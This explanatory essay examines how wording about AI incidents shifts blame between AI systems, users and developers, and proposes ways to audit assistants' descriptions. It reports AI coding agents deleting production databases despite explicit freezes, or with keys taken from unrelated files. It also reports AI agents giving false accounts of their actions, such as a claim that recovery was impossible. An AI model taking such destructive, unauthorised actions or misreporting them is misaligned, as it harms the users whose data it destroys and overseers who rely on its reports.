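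This suggests that when a system seems to act by itself, people pay less attention to its user and more to its maker. If the same is true of accidents, saying "the AI did it" could help a hospital that uses a diagnostic program and harm the company that sold it. However, Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that their two versions differed in more than language. In one, a person operated the AI, while in the other, the AI took independent actions, and it is reasonable to give an artist less credit for doing less of the work.

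Joo (*It's the AI's fault, not mine*, 2024) tested whether people blame a company less if its AI seems to have a mind. In one experiment, 163 people read about an AI that gave high-status people priority for Covid vaccines or censored important news. Some were told that the AI was a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking, owned a dog and loved Star Wars. Participants rated the fault of the AI, the programmer, the company and the government on separate seven-point scales. The description raised ratings of the AI's fault but did not significantly lower those for the programmer, the company or the government.

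In another experiment, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Some read that the AI was "Tony", a fun-loving guitarist who could make intentional decisions. This time participants had to divide 100% of the responsibility. Those who read about Tony assigned more to the AI and less to the company, each with a Cohen's d of about 0.35, but both differences were significant only on one-sided tests. Joo varied names, hobbies and mental abilities rather than grammar, so even a clear result would not show how a transitive verb affects blame.

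Dividing a fixed total of blame measures something different from rating each party on a separate scale. Suppose a reader gives a company 70 of 100 points and its programmer the other 30. If the reader then decides that Tony deserves 20, those points must come from the company or the programmer, even if the reader thinks the company is just as guilty as before. On separate scales, the company could keep its top rating. With a fixed total, more blame for the AI always means a smaller share for the humans combined, so the results can only show which of them benefits. Researchers need separate ratings to find out whether anyone thinks better of the company.

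The right measure depends on the decision. A regulator deciding whether a company deserves a sanction should ask how badly the company behaved, regardless of who else was at fault. But if a jury splits a victim's compensation by percentages, shares of blame matter a great deal. An AI has no money, so the victim would lose any percentage the jurors assigned to it unless a human or a company had to cover it.

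Participants in the Super Bowl and German crash experiments also divided 100% of the blame, so those results show shares of blame. Petersen and Almor used separate ratings, so it would be very useful to clarify their result for the company in their study.

### When the AI chooses the method

A sentence such as "the AI hacked the bank" leaves open whether anyone told it to. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied this in five experiments, each with between 50 and about 160 participants. In the basic story, a user, Henry Brown, asks an AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides on its own to hack hundreds of bank accounts. In other versions, Henry tells it to hack the bank, or the AI chooses both the goal and the method. The researchers also reversed the roles, with an AI instructing Henry to do the hacking.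 Participants rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100.

| Story | Blame on Henry | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Henry tells the AI to hack the bank | 87 | 47 |
| Henry asks for money, the AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The AI tells Henry to hack the bank | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asks for money, Henry chooses to hack | 94 | 26 |

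Participants blamed Henry much less when the AI had chosen the crime, as they should if he only made an innocent request. But they judged the AI less harshly than a person. An AI that chose to hack the bank got 74 points of blame, while Henry got 94 for the same choice. When both intended the crime, participants blamed Henry more than the AI, whether he gave the order or carried it out.

Two further experiments added more possible culprits. In one, the developer had released the AI without adequate security tests. Blame on Henry fell from 50 to about 36, even though in this version he had gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised. Ratings of the AI hardly changed, and participants considered the developer about as much a cause of the theft as the AI. In the other experiment, the researchers split the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a separate tool that carried it out,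 and blame on Henry fell to 28.

So blame on one party can fall when a story adds others, even when people rate each party separately. In an accident report, an investigator who writes about "the planning model" and "the execution tool" instead of "the AI" may make the user seem less to blame without adding any evidence about them. Nobody has tested whether this also reduces blame on the developer, because the story with two components did not mention a developer.

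Carro and Lagnado changed the facts along with the grammar. Whenever the AI did the hacking, it was also the agent of the sentence, and in the basic story it "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously". Their results therefore can't isolate the effect of agentive wording. But they show that people care about who chose the method, which verbs like "decide" indicate. "The AI decided to transfer the money" presents the AI as having made a choice, whereas "the program transferred the money" doesn't indicate whether the program made one.

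### Britain's exam algorithm

In 2020, the Covid pandemic forced England to cancel its A-level exams, which decide university places. The exam regulator, Ofqual, instead used an algorithm to calculate grades, partly from each school's past results. About 39% of students received lower grades than their teachers had submitted. After four days of public anger, the government replaced the calculated grades with the teachers' grades. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, later told students that a "mutant algorithm" had affected their results.

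Heaton, Nichele and colleagues (2023) examined how 18,239 tweets described the UK's 2020 A-level grading in *The algorithm will screw you*. Many early tweets presented the algorithm as the agent, saying it was going to "screw you", it "caused today's chaos" and it was "ruining lives". Others called it "the algorithm used to grade" the results, which leaves out who used it. Later tweets more often presented Ofqual, the government or individual ministers as the agent.

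On the day Johnson said "mutant algorithm", the most popular tweet in the dataset asked, "who set the parameters for ofqual's algorithm? ministers!" His phrase should have been ideal for him if agentive wording protects the people in charge. Even early on, some tweets blamed both the algorithm and a person. The tweet about "today's chaos" went on to discuss the other official post of Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor. Many tweets used a possessive, such as "their rigged algorithm", which refers to both the machine and its owners.

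The study can't show how often people blamed the algorithm compared with ministers, because it included only tweets that contained phrases like "Ofqual algorithm" or "A level algorithm". It missed tweets that said only that the education secretary should resign. Heaton and colleagues also inferred blame from grammar rather than asking people whom they blamed. A student who tweets that an algorithm ruined her life may hold the government entirely responsible and mention the algorithm because everyone is talking about it.

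The case suggests that the effect of a phrase can be short-lived when readers have other sources. Within days, the public learned who had commissioned the algorithm and who had ignored warnings about it. People who read about a minor failure, such as a chatbot's bad advice to one customer, may never see anything but the company's account.

### Should writers stop making AI the agent?

Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues that the phrase "AI makes a decision" blurs the difference between a system's output and a person's choice to act on it. People choose the training data, the thresholds and the uses of a system, so the commentary recommends that laws reserve "decide" for people and institutions. A law could specify which contractor uses a face-matching algorithm, who trained it and what thresholds apply, instead of saying "AI verifies identity".

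Other critics object to the idea that an AI acts at all. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) holds that agency requires intentions of one's own, whereas people set an AI system's goals from outside. It concludes that calling these systems independent agents distracts from the organisations that build and use them. The philosopher Jan Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, warns that the more people humanise AI, the more easily its creators can avoid responsibility. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the public might demand punishment for the AI itself, such as the deletion of a "rogue" chatbot, while the people who control it go unpunished.

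Institutions sometimes blame their software. In 2020, Stanford Medical Center gave early Covid vaccines to only seven of its more than 1,300 resident physicians, many of whom were treating Covid patients. According to Joo, its leaders apologised and blamed a "very complex" algorithm. Some of the protesting doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks", but they also carried signs that read "We don't trust them".

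A company can also benefit from denying that its AI made a decision. Families of deceased patients have sued the US insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that an algorithm called nH Predict systematically denied necessary care and that the company knew about its high error rate. Killoran and Park (2026) report in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* that UnitedHealth says the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every decision. Here, the plaintiffs describe the AI as the agent, while the company describes it as an instrument. A rule against agentive verbs would favour the company's version before the court had established what happened.

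Describing an AI as an instrument can also mislead. If a user asks an AI for money and it hacks a bank, "the user hacked a bank with AI" attributes to the user a crime he didn't intend. "The AI hacked the bank" is closer to the truth, although it still leaves out the developer who skipped the security tests. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that "tool" no longer fits systems that plan and use other software, and that "agent" fits in the sense of an estate agent, who acts for a landlord. This comparison needn't excuse anyone, since people who appoint an agent are often still responsible for what the agent does for them. But the paper also warns of a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is responsible for a harm.

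Whether such a gap exists depends more on the law than on grammar. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability, describes recent laws that impose duties on AI developers as a move away from the "fiction" that an AI's autonomous action breaks the chain of human accountability. If the law already holds a developer to its duties, an investigator can write "the AI acted" without excusing the developer.

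Replacing the word "agent" with "tool" would achieve little anyway. In the study of higher education research discussed earlier, *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?*, texts that called AI a "tool" contained the most verbs with the AI as the actor, since they tended to list what it could do. The verbs that Brookings recommends, such as "classify" and "rank", also make the system the actor, but "The system ranked the applicants" doesn't suggest that it had a motive. The best rule is probably to use such verbs for what the software did, avoid "decided" and "wanted" unless the report explains what they mean, and name the people who set the system up or acted on its output.

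Killoran and Park offer a different defense of the public's habit of blaming AI. They agree that an AI can't be responsible, but think complaints about it can reveal what went wrong. "I don't know how it works" suggests that the system is too opaque. "I couldn't change what it decided" suggests that it has taken too much control from people, and "it should never allow that to happen" suggests that it has violated a moral or safety standard. An institution that dismisses all three as scapegoating loses useful information.

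This is sensible advice, but Killoran and Park don't discuss how much the wording of news reports might influence the complaints. If a headline reads "AI denies care to patients", people may complain about the AI because it is named as the one who acted. An insurer that wants to learn from the complaints should give more weight to those from patients and case managers who used the system themselves.

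## How AI systems describe their own errors

In July 2025, tech entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI writes and runs code from plain-language instructions. Lemkin had told the AI eleven times, in capital letters, to change nothing without permission. On the ninth day it deleted the live database anyway, which held records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies, and it admitted doing so when Lemkin confronted it.

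Fortune (2025) includes three descriptions of the deletion. The AI wrote, "I destroyed months of work in seconds." Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the "Replit agent in development deleted data from the production database", using "agent" in the software industry's sense. The headline begins, "An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database".

All three descriptions are agentive, with the AI as the agent, and are more direct than many reports of police shootings or crashes. But the AI could delete the data only because of decisions people had made earlier. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit used a single database for previewing, testing and running an app. Lemkin's company, SaaStr, admits that it hadn't realised this, and adds that nobody could have enforced a real freeze on changes given how Replit had built its system.

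None of the three sentences mentions these decisions. Masad also called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible", without saying who had made it possible. When he turned to the repairs, he presented the company as the one acting, writing "We're actively working on a planning/chat-only mode". But he also announced that Replit would separate live databases from test ones, so an attentive reader could work out what had been wrong.

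Lemkin's question may have shaped some of the grammar of the AI's confession. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes it: "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The question already makes the AI the agent and lists two of its offences. The AI agreed and elaborated. People who retold an account of a police killing tended to copy its grammar, and a language model may do the same with a question. If Lemkin had asked why a test could reach the live data, the AI might have written about the shared database instead.

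### Nine seconds in April

A similar incident in April 2026 involved more companies. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the AI was working in a test environment when it had a problem with its login credentials. It found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to tell PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, to delete some storage, which held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and seemed to erase the backups too, though Railway later restored the data.

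PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, asked the AI to explain itself. "I guessed instead of verifying," it wrote. "I ran a destructive action without being asked."

Crane, writing as lifeof_jer, titled a post *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The AI is the subject of both sentences in the title, but in the post Crane blames "systemic failures" at two vendors and tells readers that this is not a story about one bad AI. As in the tweets about England's exam algorithm, a writer can describe software as the one acting and still hold people responsible.

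Railway's account is more varied. The title of Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* attributes a desire to the AI and describes the AI as the customer's. The text then says that Railway's own interface "honored" the request, which is a somewhat flattering way to describe deleting a customer's data. Abdelwahab writes that "the token was provisioned" with the maximum access possible. The passive spares the customer by omitting who created the key, presumably someone at PocketOS. The next sentence criticises Railway's own design for not making it obvious which kind of key to choose. Abdelwahab also discloses that customers who deleted storage on Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to reverse the decision, while a deletion command sent by software took effect immediately.

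The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a public monitor of AI incidents that includes another account of the same event, a summary labelled "AI generated". The summary in *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes an "autonomous AI coding agent" that "mistakenly deleted" the data "after misinterpreting a routine task". It names Anthropic and Cursor but not Railway, and it doesn't mention the key or the missing confirmation step. A researcher who relied on such summaries to study why AI incidents happen would conclude that this one happened because the AI misunderstood the task.

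### One failure in four sentences

An AI that has deleted a customer's records could report it in any of these ways.

| Report | Who or what acts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| I deleted the records. | The AI | The company that built it and whoever gave it access |
| The records were deleted. | Somebody or something | The AI and all the people |
| An error occurred. | Nobody | The AI, the people and the deletion itself |
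| The vendor's tool, run with full permissions, deleted the records. | The tool, and through it the vendor | Whoever ran it and granted the permissions |

The first sentence seems the most honest, and it is much better than the third. But the customer usually knows already that the AI deleted the records. They may not know who connected the AI to the live records, who allowed it to delete them and who decided against a confirmation step. "I deleted the records" omits this information, just as "the records were deleted" does. It may even be worse in one respect, because a passive with no agent at least prompts the reader to ask who did it, whereas "I" answers with something that can't pay compensation or change its own permissions.

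It's also unclear what "I" refers to. In the PocketOS confession, it could be Anthropic's model, Cursor's tool or both together. An employee who writes "we deleted your records" speaks for a company, but an AI's "I" doesn't obviously commit anyone.

Confessions like these often also include a motive or a character flaw. Replit's AI wrote that it had "panicked". In November 2026, Claude deleted a year of lecture notes by the law professor William Baude, who had asked it to renumber pages and later recovered the files from Dropbox. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, Claude told Baude that it had done so "through my own carelessness". "Carelessness" implies that the AI could and should have prevented the harm, which can lead readers to blame the AI and look no further. One reader of the Replit story on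 Tom's Hardware asked why people don't call such failures bugs. That word would have an advantage, because people generally understand that developers are responsible for fixing bugs.

The fourth sentence is the best, but "run with full permissions" is agentless. A fuller report on PocketOS might read: "Cursor's tool, running Anthropic's model, deleted the live database with a key that allowed it to delete anything, and Railway's system did not ask for confirmation." This still omits who created the key. If the AI doesn't know, it should say so, much as Draft One leaves a bracketed prompt for the police officer to fill in.

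### Companies that blame the user

Companies sometimes dispute accounts that blame their AI. The Decoder (2026) reported in a February headline that Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, "decided to delete and recreate" a customer-facing system and caused a 13-hour outage. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI".

"User error" is a nominalization that includes a culprit, but a reader could easily take the user for a customer. The user was apparently someone on Amazon's staff, since the tool was changing Amazon's own systems. In a later statement about incidents in its online shop, Amazon more clearly included both its engineers and its systems in the cause, writing that a mistake by the engineers had done more damage than it should have because "our systems allowed" it to.

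Amazon reasonably argues that the same misconfigured role could have led to an outage with any tool, or with a person typing commands. It says Kiro asks for authorization by default and users configure what it may do. But "user error, not AI" presents two compatible explanations as alternatives. An engineer can give a tool too much access, and the tool can then take a destructive step that a competent colleague with the same access would have avoided. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) describes the tool's autonomous actions as "central". The two accounts also disagree about the number of outages. The summary counts at least two, while Amazon says the report of a second one at its cloud division is entirely false.

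In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 responded to reports that an AI with access to a production server had deleted the finished season of a competition show. The Tom's Hardware headline, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, makes the AI the subject of "deletes". The programme director blamed a failed backup system. TV4's investigation blamed people rather than AI, but its phrase, "the human factor", does not identify anyone.

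### An airline and its chatbot

Air Canada tried to distance itself further from its software. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot suggested that customers could apply for the reduced fare after booking. Airline employees later told Moffatt that this was wrong and refused him a partial refund. Business Law Today notes that the airline admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words". Moffatt claimed $880, the difference between the two fares, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability* (2024).

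In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal in British Columbia ruled for Moffatt in February 2024. The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Sookman, 2024). The phrase "separate legal entity" is the tribunal's interpretation of an argument that the airline didn't explain, though news reports often attribute it to Air Canada. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

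The law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024) notes that apparently nobody gave evidence about who designed or programmed the chatbot. The tribunal didn't need that evidence, so here too the law mattered more than the grammar. But wording can matter before a case reaches a tribunal. A customer who reads "I gave you the wrong information, and I'm sorry" may accept that the chatbot made a mistake and never ask the airline for the $880.

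### Does an apology from a machine work?

People judge human culprits less harshly when they apologize by accepting blame ("I broke it"), and most research on machines suggests the same. *AI Apology* (2024), a review of this research, distinguishes apologies in which a system blames itself from those in which it blames something external. In studies of smart speakers and robot pharmacy assistants, self-blame worked better. Systems that took responsibility generally recovered better from an offence than those that didn't, especially when the offence was serious.

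Kim and Song found an exception in experiments that varied how human a system seemed and where it put the blame. Human-like systems repaired trust better when they blamed themselves, but systems that presented themselves as machines did better when they blamed something external. Perhaps "it was my fault" sounds natural from a system with a name and a voice, and odd from a program without either. If so, admitting fault could work better or worse for coding tools than blaming something external, since they chat like colleagues but do the work of software.

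It is unclear what counts as an AI system blaming itself, and in experiments on apologies a machine can count as doing so without mentioning the people who chose its data. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of which apologies people prefer from chatbots, cites "There was a failure in my speech module" as an example of a robot that accepts responsibility, although the sentence attributes the failure to a component that someone built. In the study's own scenario about bias, the chatbot attributed its mistake to biased training data. The paper leaves open what would have happened if the chatbot had blamed its code or its programmers instead.

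In the same study, participants clearly preferred some apologies over others when the chatbot had shown bias or made a factual error, but they had no clear preference when it had hallucinated, or made something up. One participant pointed out that inventing a whole article is different from mixing up a time zone. An apology may do little for users who no longer believe that the system's statements are based on anything real.

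The closest evidence on impersonal descriptions of errors concerns a human. Lozano and Laurent (2019), in *The effect of admitting fault versus shifting blame*, had 179 people read about a chief executive whose company had botched a website launch. Depending on the version, he blamed contractors, took full responsibility, or said that it wasn't anyone's fault because "technology is hard to predict". Readers then rated from 1 to 7 how far he was trying to avoid blame and protect his image. The average when he said it was nobody's fault was 5.27, closer to the 6.28 for blaming contractors than to the 2.62 for taking responsibility.

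A company that writes "an error occurred" may arouse the same suspicion. But the executive explicitly denied that anyone was at fault, whereas the error message only fails to mention anyone. Computer users have also seen many such messages. In addition, the ratings measure how evasive the executive seemed, not how much readers blamed him for the website.

The studies of machine apologies mostly measure whether users trust the system again or like its apology. There seems to be no experiment that compares "I deleted the records" with "the records were deleted" from an AI and then measures how much users blame the developer. The "Dr. A.I." experiment included questions about the company, but a narrator described the harm and the AI never apologised. The missing comparison matters because companies have a reason to prefer whatever apology restores trust, and a first-person confession could do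 that while also drawing attention away from the people who set the permissions. Restored trust isn't always good for the user, either. Lemkin told Fortune that the lesson was to challenge what the AI said.

### Seven rules against "I"

One proposal is to stop coding tools from writing like people at all. Miller (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling*, argues that a tool that reports "I've fixed the bug" implies that it has checked, while "Applied patch to line 42" invites the user to check. Miller wrote seven rules that a developer can put in a tool's configuration file:

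- no first person
- no emotional language, including apologies and words like "unfortunately"
- no hedges like "it seems", which imply someone who is unsure ("unverified" is acceptable)
- no implied preferences, such as "it would be better to"
- no phrases like "as mentioned", which imply a lasting observer
- no conversational openings like "so the issue is"
- no greetings or pleasantries

Miller tested the rules on Claude Sonnet 4 with 30 programming tasks, such as reviewing code or diagnosing an error. Each task ran 13 times with the rules and 13 times without any standing instructions, for a total of 780 conversations, each with one brief follow-up from the user. Software searched the text for 82 patterns that suggest a human writer and found 1,233 matches without the rules and 33 with them. First-person words fell from 735 to 1 and emotional words from 119 to none, and 93% of the conversations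 under the rules contained no violation.

The replies were also about half as long, at 267 words on average compared with 528. Halving the length would by itself only halve the number of matches, so the rules clearly changed the style too. But Miller did not check whether the missing words included useful explanations or warnings. A second measure, another language model's estimate of how human the text sounded, also fell, though Miller acknowledges that the method was biased towards that result.

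The experiment shows that a short list of instructions can remove "I" from one model's replies in short exchanges. It doesn't show that this helps anyone, because Miller did not measure the quality of the answers or whether users checked them more carefully. Miller calls the second question the most pressing one. The tasks also did not include long sessions in which the AI changes files by itself, the setting in which AI systems have deleted databases. None of the six types of task required the model to report harm it had done.

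Miller's style rules could make AI systems' reports of their own errors worse. Miller prefers "The test passes" to "I verified that the test passes", but the shorter sentence doesn't indicate whether anyone ran the test. By the same logic, "I deleted the records" would probably become "Records deleted", which names no agent. The rules remove the misleading "I" without naming a better agent. An eighth rule could fix this by requiring every report of a change to name the tool, the access it used and, if known, the person who granted that access.

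### Frank and false

The wording of an AI's account of an error is separate from its accuracy. After deleting Lemkin's database, Replit's AI claimed that it had "destroyed all database versions" and had no way of restoring them. The AI used the active voice and accepted all the blame, but its claim was false, because Lemkin restored the data. "An error occurred" would have been true, although it would have given Lemkin almost no information.

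The false confession did more harm than an evasive one might have, since Lemkin nearly gave up on the data. People seldom exaggerate their own guilt, so readers may be less skeptical when an AI accuses itself. The AI may have guessed that recovery was impossible rather than lied, since TechTarget reports that, according to Masad, it "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". Choosing between "I" and the passive would not have prevented such a guess. Replit addressed the problem by giving the AI the documentation.

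An AI's claims about its motives are harder to check than its claims about its actions. Engineers can find out whether the AI ran a command, but they can't confirm from a command log that it "panicked". Live Science cautions that the PocketOS confession reads like an admission, although the AI generated it from patterns in its training data and the conversation so far. A drier style doesn't solve this problem. Miller had an AI under the seven rules describe its own reliability. In flat, impersonal sentences, it wrote that the same model would produce the opposite "with equal fluency" in a different conversation.

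These incidents became news because they went so badly, so they can't show how often AI systems misreport their failures. They do suggest checking an AI's confession against records such as the command that Railway received, which Abdelwahab published. The command identifies the operation and the storage volume. It proves that the deletion happened as the AI said, but it doesn't show who created the key or why the key could delete a live database.

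## How an assistant could be audited

Comparing an AI's confession with a command log shows whether that one account is accurate. To learn whether an assistant habitually hides what certain people did, an auditor needs many accounts of events whose facts are known. The auditor has the assistant describe each event several times, changing only who acted, and counts how often the descriptions name that person. Readers can then assign blame based on the same descriptions, which shows whether the wording affects their judgments.

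### Collecting the events

Court judgments, accident investigations and companies' incident logs are good sources of test events because they usually establish who did what. The first drafts that California's SB 524 makes police keep could also help if the auditor can compare them with the recordings. For each event, the auditor lists the facts that the assistant will receive: who acted, what they did, whom it harmed and how certain each point is. Some events should have no known culprit, because otherwise an assistant that always names somebody would get a perfect score.

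Famous events make poor tests, since a model may remember the culprit from its training data. Changing the names and places reduces this problem.

The auditor should also give the facts in more than one wording, because a model may copy the grammar of its source, as people do when they retell a story. Half of the prompts could say "an officer shot the man", and the other half could say "the man was shot" and identify the officer in a separate sentence. If the assistant leaves out the officer only after the second wording, it is probably copying its source. If it leaves out the officer after both, it tends to do so regardless of the source's wording.

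### Changing only the actor

In a matched-event test, the assistant describes the same event with different actors. It might get one list of facts in which a police officer shoots a man, and another in which a neighbour shoots him. If the assistant names the neighbour in 95% of its descriptions but the officer in only 85%, it treats them differently, even though both lists make it equally clear who fired.

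Unless an audit matches the events it compares, differences between them can look like bias. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) analysed 444 passages in which four models reasoned about the war in Ukraine. Russia was the grammatical subject 60% to 66% of the time, and "advance into" appeared 77 times near Russia and never near Ukraine. The paper treats this as slanted framing. But the passages concerned questions from prediction markets, and if most of those were about whether Russia would capture a particular town, a fair answer would also make Russia the subject.

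An auditor can also test whether a model favours the company that made it. Suppose Claude, made by Anthropic, writes pairs of incident reports that differ only in whether an Anthropic tool or an OpenAI tool deleted a customer's records. If it leaves out Anthropic's name more often than OpenAI's, favouritism is one explanation, but the texts it learned from may do the same. Giving an OpenAI model the same task helps to separate these explanations. If both models leave out Anthropic more often, favouritism towards their makers can't explain why both do. If each leaves out its own maker more often, favouritism becomes more plausible.

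Swapping a human for an AI is harder, because people also build and use the AI. The auditor should therefore count separately how often the text names the AI, its developer and the organisation that used it. *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?*, the study of research on AI in higher education, found that abstracts mentioned AI 2,050 times but its providers and developers only 25 times. An auditor who simply accepted "the AI" as the agent would miss how rarely the companies were mentioned.

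A model's descriptions can also vary when the event stays the same, as models' verdicts on quarrels did. An auditor should therefore request several descriptions of each event and also make neutral edits, such as changing the day of the week. A difference in how the assistant describes officers and civilians means little unless it is larger than the differences these edits produce. The auditor should count refusals separately, because an assistant could also protect a group by declining to describe what its members did.

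### Who does the text name?

The auditor checks whether each description presents the known agent as the one who did the harm. Saying "an officer" is enough, because leaving out a personal name may protect someone's privacy without hiding what happened. The naming rate is the share of descriptions that identify the agent in this way. Calculating it for opening sentences as well as whole texts is useful because many people read only the first sentence.

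An auditor can use semantic role labelling for much of this work, but has to choose which verbs to look for. Moreno-Medina and colleagues analysed television news by searching for a short list of verbs, such as "kill", "shoot" and "strike", along with the intransitive "die". An audit of hospital reports or software failures would need different verbs.

Simpler tools count grammatical forms without checking whether the agent is named. *Linguistic Passiveness in Earnings Calls and Stock Returns* (2026) uses a program called PassivePy to measure the share of sentences that are passive. This is fast and easy to repeat, but it counts "the man was killed by an officer", which names the agent, and misses "the man died", which doesn't. Ziems and Yang improved on such counts by separating passives that name the agent from those that don't, but their method still misses agents left out by using nouns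 or intransitive verbs.

The higher education study found passives by searching for a form of "be" followed by a past participle, which doesn't show whether the writer knew who had acted. The study's count of duties is a better model for an audit. The study classified 166 expressions of obligation, such as "must" and "should", by who had to act. In 33 cases the text assigned the duty to no one, and in another 30 it assigned the duty to something like "policy" or "curriculum" instead of the people responsible.

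Recent work on retelling the news shows that counting passives can be badly misleading. In *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026) had three small commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic rewrite 2,000 news articles, each as a summary and as a story of about 200 words told by an assigned narrator, such as a victim, a neighbour or a neutral observer. Models from the other two companies then compared each text with the original article. Among other things, they looked for a "vanishing actor", a harmful act whose agent is named in the article but not in the new text.

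Passives made up 13.5% of the verbs in the articles, 11.4% in the summaries and 6.5% in the stories, but the judges found vanishing actors about six times as often in the stories as in the summaries. One article reported that a man had persuaded his former partner to come to his home and had then allegedly raped her. The story said that the man invited her and that, as they talked, the conversation "escalated into an alleged sexual assault". Every clause in the story's version is active, but the subject of the last one is the conversation rather than the man.

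Semantic role labelling alone might miss this too, because "escalated" has a subject. Two people should therefore separately check a sample of the software's labels and every description in which an abstract noun stands for the harm. They should not know which model wrote the text, and the auditor should report how often they agree.

In the same study, the judges also looked for reversed roles and for causes no longer linked to their effects. Both judges found the same problem with responsibility in 6.4% of the stories but only 0.4% of the summaries. The stories were harder to get right because the prompt asked for a vivid account in someone else's voice. Someone who asks an assistant for a plain summary is therefore less likely to lose sight of who acted than someone who asks for a dramatic retelling.

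### Counting false accusations

An assistant can raise its naming rate by naming people who may be innocent, so the auditor should also calculate how often the assistant names a culprit when the facts don't establish one. "He shot her" is an error if the source says only that police suspect him.

Park and colleagues looked for errors such as swapping the perpetrator and the victim, adding facts that were not in the article, and dropping attributions like "police said", which can present a suspicion as a fact. The judges never found swapped roles in the summaries, but they found missing attributions more often in summaries than in stories. That comparison is not quite fair, because the judges could excuse a change in a story if it suited the narrator, while they counted every change they found in a summary as an error.

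Of the distortions in the stories that affected the perpetrator's responsibility in a clear direction, 67% reduced it. Most of the rest increased it, so an audit that checked only for missing agents would overlook a substantial minority of the distortions. The direction depended on the narrator. Neutral observers reduced the perpetrator's responsibility in 35 cases and increased it in two, while bereaved relatives reduced it in 30 and increased it in 44.

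Ordinary fact-checking misses most omissions, because a sentence that leaves out the culprit can still be true. Park and colleagues checked 1,445 stories claim by claim and found nothing that contradicted the article in 562 of them. At least one judge found a problem with responsibility in 34% of these apparently accurate stories, but both judges agreed there was a problem in only 27 (about 5%), which is the safer figure.

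### From wording to blame

Differences in wording matter for blame only if readers react to them. An auditor can estimate the overall effect by combining counts from the texts with results from experiments on readers:

change in blame = sum over constructions of (AI share − human share) × effect of the construction

The effect is how much blame changes when readers see that construction instead of an agentive description. In this invented example, an assistant uses fewer agentless passives than human writers but more intransitive verbs combined with a nominalization, as in "a man died in an officer-involved shooting". Each construction lowers the share of readers who hold the officer responsible by 9 percentage points, as in the experiment on a police killing.

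| Construction | Human share | AI share | Effect on blame | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless passive | 20% | 10% | −9 points | +0.90 |
| Intransitive with nominalization | 10% | 18% | −9 points | −0.72 |
| Everything else | 70% | 72% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | +0.18 |

The assistant would raise blame by about 0.2 points, which is negligible. An auditor who counted only passives would have predicted a rise of 0.9 points, and one who counted only nominalizations would have predicted a fall of 0.7.

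The answer depends heavily on the assumed effects. The 9-point figure is an average across the two kinds of wording. If the agentless passive lowered blame by 6 points and the intransitive lowered it by 12, the same assistant would reduce blame by 0.36 points. Without reliable figures for each construction, the auditor may not know whether the assistant raises or lowers blame.

The formula also assumes that each account uses one construction throughout, as the versions in the experiment largely did. A real report may say "a man died" in the headline and "the officer fired twice" in the third sentence, and nobody has measured how much the later sentence offsets the headline's effect on blame. An auditor should therefore calculate the shares from whole accounts, grouped by whether they ever name the agent, rather than from single sentences.

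Two other assumptions are that the effects carry over to different events and that readers respond to AI-written text as they do to human writing. The first is doubtful because the average effect of wording across Posavec's thirteen accident stories was close to zero. The formula is most useful for checking whether a suspected bias could plausibly matter and for finding which missing measurement would change the answer most.

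### How many readers it takes

It would be more direct to show people the AI's accounts and the human ones and ask whom they blame. The trouble is the number of people this requires. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number of readers needed in each group is then roughly

7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

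where p and q are the shares of readers in the two groups who hold the officer responsible. Because of the square, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of readers.

| Fall in the share who blame the officer | Readers needed per group |
|---|---|
| From 69% to 60% | about 440 |
| From 69% to 68% | about 34,000 |
| From 69% to 68.8% | about 840,000 |

The first row matches the effect of leaving the officer out of a news report, which is large enough for an ordinary online experiment to detect. An assistant that leaves out officers only slightly more often than it leaves out civilians would have a far smaller effect on the average reader.

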